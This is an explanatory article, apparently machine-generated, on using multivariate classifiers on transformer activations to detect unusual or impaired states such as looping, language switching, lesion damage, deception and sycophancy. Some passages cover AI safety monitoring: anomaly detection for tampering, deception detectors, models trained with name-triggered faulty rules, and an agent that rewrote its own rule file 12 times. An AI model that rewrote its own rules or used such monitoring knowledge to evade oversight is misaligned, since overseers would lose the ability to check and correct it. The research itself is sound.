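# Detecting unusual internal states of AI systems from activations using multivariate classifiers

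## What it means to read an AI system's state from its activations

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which whoever runs the network can record. Several lines of research use these recordings to tell whether an AI system is working normally or has entered an unusual or impaired state. The main tool is the multivariate classifier, a statistical model that combines many measurements into a single score. Researchers fit the classifier to records of activations and behaviour from the same episodes, then apply it where behaviour alone would reveal the system's state too late or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and almost all of these models are transformers.

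### How a transformer produces activations

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation step by step. The network first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in the text so far. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens; the feedforward block works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it starts from. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so that for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$

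$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\le i}$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to and including this one. After the last layer the network turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again for the next position.

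The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. This makes the stream the obvious place to record, since a single vector from layer 20 holds the accumulated contributions of the first twenty layers.

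These vectors are long. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384. Recording the residual stream after every layer therefore produces 131,072 numbers per token for the small model and about two million for the large one. A 500-token reply from the small model produces about 65 million numbers.

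Newer designs can add a choice about what to record. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 61-layer model with a basic vector length of 7,168 and a residual stream four times as wide. Each layer receives a weighted mix of the stream's four strands, so a researcher has to choose between recording all 28,672 numbers and recording the 7,168 that the layer receives. The model also accepts a million tokens of context. In practice, researchers reduce this data before giving it to a classifier. They pick one or a few layers, select some tokens or average over them, and often compress the result further.

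### One chatbot, two records

Suppose a chatbot has been helping someone for an hour and starts repeating itself around the fortieth exchange. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes this failure as especially visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own machines, and in models with weights stored at reduced precision. Once a loop begins, the model's own output sustains it, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens. *LoopGuard* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes a state in which the next token becomes almost certain and the model has trouble getting out.

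Looping is a *state* because it persists. A state is a condition of the system that shapes many outputs and lasts for a response, for a conversation, or for as long as the weights stay the same, so a single repeated word does not count as one.

Here are five exchanges from such a conversation, with invented numbers.

| Exchange | Copying feature | Request feature | Repeated phrases per 100 words | Questions left unanswered |
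|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: ordinary answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 12: user asks for a song's chorus again | 0.9 | 0.8 | 30 | 0 of 1 |
| 25: user asks for a quotation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 0 of 3 |
| 41: loop beginning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 of 3 |
| 48: full loop | 0.8 | 0.2 | 35 | 2 of 2 |

The first two columns of numbers come from activations. An *internal feature* is any quantity computed from activations and given to a classifier, such as a raw coordinate, a summary statistic, or, as here, the strength of the residual stream along a chosen direction. The strength along one of these directions rises when the model copies earlier text, and along the other when the user has asked for repetition. (Interpretability papers often use "feature" more narrowly; Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for properties of the input that a human can interpret.) The last two columns form the *behavioural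 profile*, a vector of scores describing what the system did.

A state is *unusual* if it is rare or absent in a *reference set*, the examples chosen to represent normal operation. An unusual state need not be harmful. Exchange 12, for example, is harmless but would be unusual if the reference set contained only office correspondence. A state is *impaired* if the system does measurably worse than it normally does at something it should do. The chatbot is impaired in exchanges 41 and 48 because it leaves questions unanswered that it would normally answer. A chatbot that has always been poor at long division is not impaired when it gets a long division problem wrong.

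One reason to record activations, rather than just read the text for loops, is that the trouble may start before it is obvious. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. In runs of one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already growing more frequent before the loop began. The experimenters also inserted the word "purple" into a conversation where it had not occurred, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it.

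*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on the open Qwen models, gives evidence from activations, rather than behaviour, for a related failure in which a reply suddenly switches language. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In all five models examined, the average strength of a Chinese-language direction rose over the tokens before the first unwanted Chinese token. Subtracting that direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect, so the Chinese direction seems to help cause the switch. But the averages come only from replies that did switch. They don't show how often the same rise happens in replies where nothing goes wrong, and the usefulness of a warning system depends on that rate.

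The other reason to read activations is that the same text can have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that repetition following ordinary prose and repetition induced by examples in the prompt have distinct mechanisms, so a classifier fitted on one kind could easily miss the other. It is also unclear which layers to read. Earlier studies, often using artificially constructed repetition, found the relevant features mostly in middle and final layers. *Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) studied naturally occurring loops, mainly in models that process images as well as text, and reported related changes in early layers of text-only models too.

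### Why classifiers weigh many features together

Go back to the table and try to find the loop with one feature. A high copying value will not do, since the harmless chorus has the highest of all. A low request value will not do either: exchange 3 has the same value as exchange 41. Subtract the second feature from the first, though, and the three healthy exchanges all come to 0.1, while the loop comes to 0.5 and 0.6. A linear classifier does this kind of arithmetic with more terms. It computes

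$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p + b$$

from $p$ features, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that it learns from data, and flags the case when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Here the weights would be 1 and −1.

The transformer architecture gives another reason not to expect a state to sit in a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The architecture therefore favours no particular coordinate, and a state that lines up with one axis before the rotation can spread over thousands of them afterwards. Neurons inside the feedforward block are a partial exception. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, which, according to Ferrando and colleagues, makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

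A classifier can also combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose each of a hundred independent features shifts by only 0.3 standard deviations when the system enters the state. No single feature is much use, but the best weighted sum of all hundred shifts by $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$ standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Correlations between real features can shrink or enlarge this gain. The weights also have to be estimated from data. With 131,072 features and a few hundred replies, some set of weights will almost always separate any two groups of replies perfectly, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss.

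### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a classifier scores ten replies, four from loops and six normal. The looping replies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the normal ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.55, the classifier flags three of the four loops and one of the six normal replies. Its *false positive rate*, the share of normal cases that it flags, is therefore one in six, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the classifier then misses two of the four loops. Lowering it to 0.28 lets the classifier catch all four loops but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

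The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary that does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Four loops and six normal replies make 24 pairs. The loops scoring 0.9 and 0.8 rank above all six normal replies, the one at 0.6 ranks above five, and the one at 0.3 ranks above three. The loop therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. If their values follow normal distributions, the hundred weak features above have an AUROC of about 0.58 each and 0.98 together.

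A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm when the state it detects is rare. In one comparison in *Qwen-Scope*, a model with ordinary fine-tuning switched into Chinese without reason in 0.96% of its replies. Over a thousand such replies, a detector with a 17% false positive rate would raise about 165 false alarms while finding some of the roughly ten real cases.

### Three different tasks

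People who fit classifiers to activations are usually trying to do one of three things, and each needs different data.

To recognise a named state, a classifier must be trained on labelled examples, such as several hundred looping replies and several hundred ordinary ones. It learns weights that separate the two groups, so it detects only looping. If the chatbot starts inventing references instead, there is no particular reason to expect the score to change.

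Researchers can look for dimensions that activations and behaviour share without naming the state in advance. They put the internal features in a table $X$ with one row per reply, and the behavioural scores in a table $Y$ with the same rows. They then find weights $a$ and $b$ that make $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible (canonical correlation analysis is the textbook version). For the chatbot, one such pair might link copying-minus-request to a mixture of repetition and unanswered questions. That would suggest a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity behind several measurements that vary together. Researchers would still have to work out what the variable is, and it may just be the length of the conversation.

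Flagging departures from a reference set requires only normal examples. The classifier measures how far a new activation vector lies from the reference vectors, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features normally vary together. In principle, this can detect a failure that nobody has thought of, but it can also flag the chorus at exchange 12, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

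### Where the methods come from

No single established method carries the name of this subject. It is an assembly of techniques from neuroscience, machine learning and AI safety research.

The oldest part of this work is the pattern classification of brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, and neuroscientists feed the pattern across many cubes to a classifier to infer what a person is looking at. In one experiment, researchers identified which of 120 images a person was viewing. Clinical researchers later applied similar classifiers to patients with disorders of consciousness, who have come out of a coma but respond little or not at all. The classifier combines many measures of brain activity, and its labels usually come from examining the patient's behaviour at the bedside. This is the closest precedent for pairing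 records of internal activity with records of behaviour, but a patient may be aware and unable to show it, in which case the label is wrong. Methods calibrated on humans also may not carry over to neural networks.

In machine learning, the same idea is called probing. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks, without altering the networks, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers let a probe cut the error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore shows only that information is available at some point in a network,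 not that the network has learned to use it. Alain and Bengio also warned that probes with too many features can fit noise, and suggested reducing the number by taking random subsets or averaging.

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) brought the idea of flagging departures into AI safety research in 2022, when he proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses as its main example a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Christiano planned to find the explanation for the prediction in trusted cases and then check whether it still holds in a new one. The method should flag an input only when the model processes it in an unusual way, however ordinary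 or strange the input itself is.

ARC conceded that it had no adequate formal notion of "explanation", and later experiments mostly used statistics instead. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) hypothesized that anomalous processing produces activations that are statistical outliers among those from trusted examples. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then fitted detectors on easy, correctly answered questions and tested them on hard questions with both kinds of names. One detector, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

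## Defining the state to be detected and recording behaviour

Before fitting a classifier, researchers have to decide what counts as one case, which cases count as normal, and what puts a case in the state they want to detect. These decisions limit what they can conclude from a high score.

### The unit and the reference set

The case to be classified can be a token, a response, a conversation or a whole model. An unwanted switch into Chinese happens at a single token, so a detector has to score tokens to catch it in time. A loop takes many tokens to show, so the natural case is the response. When a model loses track of a user's request over an hour, the case is the conversation. Damaged weights can affect every response until someone replaces them, so the case is the model.

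The unit also determines how much evidence a data set contains. Suppose someone records 1,000 replies from a damaged model and 1,000 from an intact copy. The data include only one damaged model, so a classifier that separates the two sets may have learned a quirk of that particular damage. The same problem arose in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), which damaged five language models in some 2,500 different ways and compared damage to attention with damage to feedforward blocks. Counting each combination of model, layer and severity as a unit gave 360 units and strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.0004). Counting each model as a unit gave p = 0.091, and counting each model family gave p = 0.333, although the difference ran in broadly the same direction every time. With only three families, a test of that kind cannot reach the usual threshold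 of 0.05, whatever the data.

The choice of reference set can change which model looks abnormal. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, compared the internal activity of three models of similar size. Activity was spread evenly across the layers in Gemma-2-2B, while nearly all of it was in the first two feedforward blocks in Llama-3.2-3B. Llama looks pathological if Gemma is the reference, but Gemma looks wastefully diffuse if Llama is. Jeong calls this baseline bias and recommends comparing a model with itself, for instance before and after fine-tuning, or with a well-defined group of close relatives. However, when a model is compared with itself, any fault it had from the start counts as normal.

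### Cause, behaviour or internal activity

Researchers can define a state by its cause, for example "half the weights in this matrix are zero". The label is then certain, but the damage may have no effect.

Defining the state by behaviour focuses on what users care about but groups different causes under one label. It also makes the label depend on the rule for drawing each token from the model's probabilities. Roll and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and some of their damaged models fell into loops. When they drew tokens at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities and penalised repetition, the loops disappeared from one heavily affected group. The weights, the prompts and the activations up to the first generated token were the same. Anyone recording behaviour alongside activations therefore needs to store the decoding settings too.

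The third option is to define the state by internal activity, for example as any activation vector beyond a certain distance from the reference set. This avoids having to judge behaviour, but a classifier that uses the same activations will match these labels almost by construction, so its accuracy is no evidence that the state matters.

Some states are hard to define in any of these three ways. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field currently lacks the examples needed to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, because people must be able to confidently label each example as deceptive or honest. They discuss several workarounds, which they find valuable but insufficient alone. Looping is easier to label because it doesn't require knowing what the model was trying to achieve.

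Jeong proposes recording behaviour and internals separately and marking each as normal or pathological. That gives four combinations.

| Behaviour | Internals | What the combination would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No sign of a fault |
| Abnormal | Normal | A cause outside the weights, such as the instructions or memory files |
| Normal | Abnormal | A latent fault that may surface under other conditions |
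| Abnormal | Abnormal | A fault in the model itself |

Jeong interprets only the two mismatched combinations; the readings of the other two are the obvious way to complete the scheme. Jeong proposes these inferences but reports no test of whether they hold.

Instructions influence a model by changing its activations, so "normal internals" means one thing to someone inspecting weights and another to someone recording activations. This ambiguity appears in Jeong's *Model Medicine*, which describes an agent that rewrote its own file of behavioural rules 12 times in 30 days while its weights stayed fixed. *Model Medicine* says in one passage that a scan at any moment would have looked healthy, but in another it classifies the same drift as an internal abnormality.

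Normal behaviour with abnormal internals can be interpreted as robustness as well as a "latent fault". Jeong zeroed, doubled or averaged out single components of Gemma-2-2B while it completed the sentence "The capital of France is". None of the 30 interventions changed the model's top prediction, which Jeong takes as a sign of robustness. Without further evidence, we cannot distinguish a latent fault from a harmless oddity.

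The one formal case report that Jeong describes also shows how easily behaviour induced in an experiment can be diagnosed as a disorder. In a simulation with scarce resources, agents running on Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time under one assigned persona and 15% under another. Jeong first classified this as a disorder, then withdrew the label because a stress test shows what a model can do under pressure, and the model may never do it in ordinary use. The revised scheme has three levels: a *vulnerability* seen in controlled experiments, a *provisional disorder* seen in limited deployment, and a *confirmed disorder* seen in unrestricted deployment with measurable impairment and harm.

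### Obtaining cases whose state is known

Training and testing a classifier takes cases with trustworthy labels, and researchers have five main ways to get them. Four involve inducing the state.

**Prompting** takes the least effort. The experimenter tells the model to repeat itself or to lie, and so knows the instruction was there, but it is much less certain that the model enters the same state that arises without instruction. In the invented chatbot example, the request feature was high when the user asked for a chorus and low during the real loop. A classifier trained on prompted repetition would learn that a high request value signals looping, which is backwards.

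Fine-tuning trains the behaviour into the weights, so it appears without an instruction and the experimenter can measure how often it does. Johnston and colleagues used this method to make models that followed faulty rules. But training on a narrow set of examples also changes the tone, topic and length of the model's outputs, and a classifier can detect any of these changes instead of the behaviour. Comparison with a second model fine-tuned on similar but harmless text helps to separate these changes from the behaviour. Even with this control, a model that has learned to imitate a failure may produce it differently from a model that is actually failing.

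**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the activations at a chosen layer and strength, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed in the model. But the residual stream carries the added vector to later layers, where a classifier can detect the vector itself regardless of how the model behaves. Strong steering can also push activations to values they never take in normal use. These problems matter less when steering serves as a causal test, as it did when the Qwen researchers subtracted a Chinese-language direction.

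With **lesions**, the experimenter knows the cause but still has to measure the effect. Lesions can also put a network into conditions it never met in training, so Roll and colleagues treat their results as a controlled stress test. The closest counterpart in deployment is probably storing weights at reduced precision, which changes all of them slightly but deletes none.

**Natural failures** in logs are genuine cases and occur in realistic proportions. But their causes are usually unknown, their labels depend on the person or model reading the text, and noticed failures are over-represented. They are also rare. At the 0.96% rate of unwanted language switching in *Qwen-Scope*, collecting 300 cases would take about 31,000 replies. Text-only logs are still usable, because running the saved tokens through the same version of the model recovers the activations, apart from small numerical differences.

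### Damaging language models on purpose

The lesion experiments by Roll and colleagues provide a large, carefully documented set of cases with known causes. They used five models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, each with about a billion parameters. Three of the models were tuned to follow instructions. The experiments targeted seven weight matrices in each layer. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them. The other three (gate, up and down) make up the feedforward block.

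To damage a matrix $W$, they multiplied it entry by entry with a random mask:

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s).$$

Each weight becomes zero with probability $s$, the severity, which takes the values 0 (intact), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every damaged model answered the same 20 prompts, such as requests to talk about its first job, repeat the word "catastrophe", or say whether police question witnesses. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer yes or no for 21 symptoms taken from the study of aphasia, the loss of language that follows brain damage. This produced 112,426 scored outputs from damaged models. A damaged model's behavioural profile is the share of its answers that show each symptom.

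Some of the failures are easy to recognise. Deleting the key matrix of a middle layer made Gemma describe a scene by repeating "The boy is pushing the girl". Deleting the first layer's gate matrix made it produce little but the word "the".

Feedforward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, compared with 56.8% for attention damage. The mix of symptoms also differed. When each profile is treated as a point in 21-dimensional space, the average feedforward and attention profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart, and 8.05 points apart when the matrix was removed entirely. Much of the gap came from unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after feedforward damage. Of the eight largest differences, only that one and the difference in false starts (0.98 points) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Roll and colleagues also conclude that attention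 damage disproportionately affects fluency, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that false starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after feedforward damage.

These are differences between averages, and they barely help to locate the damage in a single model. Roll and colleagues trained a classifier to infer from one damaged model's profile whether the damage was in attention or feedforward weights. On models it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.58. Individual profiles depend heavily on chance. In a smaller check, redrawing the random mask for the same matrix moved the profile by 13.5 points on average, while switching from the key matrix to a feedforward matrix moved it by 17.3. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to where the damage is, at least with 20 prompts and these 21 symptoms.

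The depth of the damage had a clearer effect. Omitted function words and word endings peaked when the damage was in the earliest layers, and most semantic symptoms peaked in the first half of the network. Phonological and fluency symptoms, such as malformed words and false starts, peaked about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The late peaks deserve some caution because Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom to its own minimum and maximum, which hides how rare some symptoms were. Phonological symptoms, for example, appeared in only 0.2% of outputs on average.

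Models tuned to follow instructions had an 81% lower symptom burden than their base versions, with similar proportions of each symptom (the correlation averaged 0.857). Some of the difference in burden may be unrelated to damage, because a base model has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, and a judge may well mark even an undamaged one as off-topic.

The effect of damage also depended on model size. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers can compensate. Damaging several layers at once did produce symptoms. At 25% severity, gate damage caused repetition loops in 41% of answers and key damage in 2%. The 7B experiments were small, and the model is itself much smaller than current commercial systems. Researchers who use single-layer lesions as labelled examples of impairment in a large model may find that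 the lesioned model is not impaired.

A side check in the same study is relevant to Jeong's four combinations. Coarse linear probes of the damaged models' activations changed by less than 2%. Someone relying on those probes could have judged the internals normal and blamed the instructions, when the fault was in the weights. Other measures of the same activations did change, so the verdict depends on which internal features the examiner chooses to measure.

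### Damaged models and human patients

Because the symptoms are clinical, Roll and colleagues could score people on the same scale as models. They used 6,000 transcripts from the AphasiaBank research archive, covering five types of aphasia and a control group. The table shows their most closely matched comparison, between people telling stories and models answering open-ended prompts. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in that category.

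| Symptom category | Intact models | Damaged models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, stock phrases, off-topic | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The symptoms of damaged models differ considerably from those of patients. Difficulty finding words was one of the most common human symptoms, appearing in 22.2% of all human transcripts, but it appeared in only 0.3% of the damaged models' outputs. Patients' symptoms also cluster in ways the models' symptoms did not. Among texts that human experts had labelled, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a rule for the classical syndromes, compared with none of the 255 model samples.

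The figures for intact models may matter more for detection. Averaged over all layers and severities, damaged models had nearly the same symptom profile on these prompts as intact ones. Most of the looping and wandering also occurred in the intact models, probably encouraged by greedy decoding, so a raw symptom count is a bad label for "impaired". This baseline doesn't undermine the comparison between attention and feedforward damage, which changed little when it was subtracted.

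Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion a few months earlier in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They looked for damage resembling Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They fine-tuned models on patients' transcripts, 313 samples for Broca's and 63 for Wernicke's, and ranked the models' components by how much they contributed to learning each kind of speech. Then they overwrote up to 2% of the top-ranked components with random values and gave the models a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

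Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. In a conventional model, damage to the Broca and Wernicke components led to similarly low scores. But in OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke components lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca components. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feedforward block into 64 small networks and uses eight of them for each token.

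This is decent evidence that the ranking finds components that matter for language, but the evidence for distinct syndromes is weaker. The test score measures overall severity, so two curves falling at different speeds do not establish two kinds of impairment. Wang and colleagues used a text classifier to check for Broca-like and Wernicke-like style, and it assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but they checked the fine-tuned models and not the damaged ones. For the damaged models, they present answers to one prompt, "How are you today?" The clinical cut-off also adds little, because scores below 93.8 count as aphasia and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a very slight loss is enough for a diagnosis.

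The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to help choose which components to damage, while Roll and colleagues damaged every layer in turn and looked at what usually happened. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblances to aphasia, but only one, between key-matrix damage and anomic aphasia (mainly trouble finding words), remained significant after correction across the whole table. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) supports the idea that suitable damage can produce human-like errors. In a picture-naming task, particular lesions reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors, although one type of error, formal paraphasia (substituting a word that sounds similar), was much rarer in the model. A match found among many possible lesions shows that a model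 can fail in that way but gives no reason to expect that it will, and a detector has to handle the failures that damage usually causes.

### How reliable the behavioural scores are

Nearly all the symptom rates above depend on an automated judge. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) tested this judge against five speech-language pathologists on text from patients and damaged models. The pathologists labelled 561 texts, but only 82 had more than one rater, so the agreement figures are based on those 82.

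The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Chance agreement is high when symptoms are rare, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. The 2026 lesion study has a good example. A second judge, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of decisions, which sounds excellent, but kappa was only 0.455. The two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement.

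| How the symptoms are averaged | Between experts | Judge and expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| All symptoms equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |
| Excluding symptoms that never occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Weighted by how often each occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |

The 0.794 is an artefact of symptoms that never occurred in the sample. The judge got a perfect score on each by never reporting it, while the experts' kappa was undefined or counted as zero. Roll and colleagues therefore prefer the weighted figures and describe the judge as comparable to human experts. That description is fair, but both weighted figures are low. The judge also had an easier target, since it was compared with a majority vote, which is usually less erratic than the single colleague's opinion each expert was compared with.

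A more serious problem is that the symptom scores depended on which model judged the answers. In the 2026 study, a judge based on Qwen agreed with Gemini barely better than chance (kappa 0.026). Gemma 4 and Gemini scored the same balanced set of answers and found gaps of similar size between key-matrix and feedforward damage, 9.86 and 9.16 points. But the directions of those gaps, compared symptom by symptom, had a cosine similarity of −0.38, so the judges tended to disagree about which symptoms went with which kind of damage. The finding that the two kinds of damage differ is therefore much more reliable than any claim about a particular symptom. Simple counts that need no judge, such as the share of distinct words and the amount of repeated text, also separated the two kinds of damage.

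Errors like these end up in a classifier's training labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are impaired, and a judge correctly marks 80 of them but also marks 45 unimpaired replies. More than a third of the 125 replies marked as impaired are then mislabelled. Random mistakes make the impaired state harder for the classifier to learn and make its measured performance lower than its true performance. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the judge tends to mark short answers as impaired, the classifier can learn to detect short answers instead and still score very well against the judge's labels.

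### Asking the model about its state

A self-report is a kind of behaviour, so a researcher can add it to the profile like any other score. Jeong goes further and proposes a "Model Perspective" section for case reports, in which the model reads its diagnostic findings and responds. The response may reveal something about how the model handles such information, but it is weak evidence for the diagnosis because the model has already read the findings and, as Jeong recognises, may simply agree with them.

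Some of Jeong's examples show that a self-report is worth having when it can be checked. One agent, created for a single task, wrote that it had felt genuine curiosity about posts it had read, but there is no internal measurement to check this against. The agent that rewrote its rules described its changes by running a file comparison, and anyone can verify the result from the file's history.

When there is no record of a model's internal state to check its reports against, experimenters can inject a known state. They add a vector for a concept to the activations, ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and compare its answer with the injected concept. Runs without an injection are essential, because a model that always reports something odd would otherwise appear to detect every injection. A model can also answer correctly without any self-monitoring, since a vector for "ocean"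 makes the word "ocean" more likely in whatever the model writes next, including its answer. A report is more convincing if it comes before the concept has appeared in the text, when the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

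## Training a classifier on labelled states

A classifier needs the same list of inputs for every case, but labelled replies vary in length, and each token has a separate activation vector at every layer. Much of the procedure is turning these vectors into one list without losing the evidence of the state.

### Choosing layers and tokens

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran the whole procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. To choose a layer, they fitted a quick classifier at each of the model's 32 layers and compared the results by cross-validation, which involves fitting on four fifths of the training examples, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating until every example has been scored. The best layer was 12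 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. For deception, the choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered, because the classifier at each of them had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

A researcher can also combine several layers instead of picking one. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a classifier that learns to combine vectors first across tokens and then across layers. This keeps more of the information in the activations, but the classifier has more parameters to fit from the same examples.

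The choice of tokens matters most when the text reveals the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) tells the model to be honest or deceptive. A classifier given those tokens could just recognise the word "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio therefore used only the tokens of the reply, which was the same true statement in both versions, cut off five words before its end. Any difference in activations must come from what the model carried over from the instruction. But the classifier may still be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than an intention to deceive. In the high-stakes data, they also dropped the markers that separate turns, because these are identical in every conversation and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

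### Pooling over tokens

Researchers then combine the activations from the chosen tokens into one vector or one score, a step called pooling. They can use only the last token, average over all the tokens, or score each token and keep the highest score. The right choice depends on where the evidence is in the text.

Suppose a reply has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the state raises one token's score by 4, the average score rises by only 0.04 and gives an AUROC of about 0.61, while the maximum score gives more than 0.9. If the state instead raises every token's score by 0.3, the average gives 0.98 and the maximum only 0.69.

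Attention pooling learns where to look. It gives each token's vector $x_t$ a weight that depends on the vector itself, then scores the weighted average:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\, v^\top x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q^\top x_u}}.$$

Training sets both $q$, which determines the weights, and $v$, which determines the score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several such weightings in parallel, after passing each token's activations through a small network. It also points out that attention pooling does not have to be recomputed from scratch at every new token. This is because each new token adds one term to the sum in the formula's numerator and one to the sum in its denominator.

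*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling methods on conversations unlike the training data. Attention pooling, plain averaging, and an average weighted by the tokens' own scores did best, and all three use every token. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Bajwa and Poesio also found this for high stakes, where averaging with logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new data and the last-token classifiers reached about 0.69. For sycophancy, though, the last token was best, at 0.879. The sycophantic and honest replies in that data followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference. The result therefore reflects the data set as much as sycophancy, and freely written replies could easily favour a different method.

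### Standardising and reducing dimensions

Some coordinates of the residual stream are hundreds of times larger than others, so most pipelines standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data only. Without this step, a penalty on large weights would treat coordinates unequally, and distances between activations would mostly reflect the largest coordinates.

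In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to activations from the middle layers of ten models. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The first direction alone accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because the models produce a few extremely large values at certain tokens, largely regardless of the input. Leaving out the first token cut the first direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so researchers have to check whether this fix works for each model.

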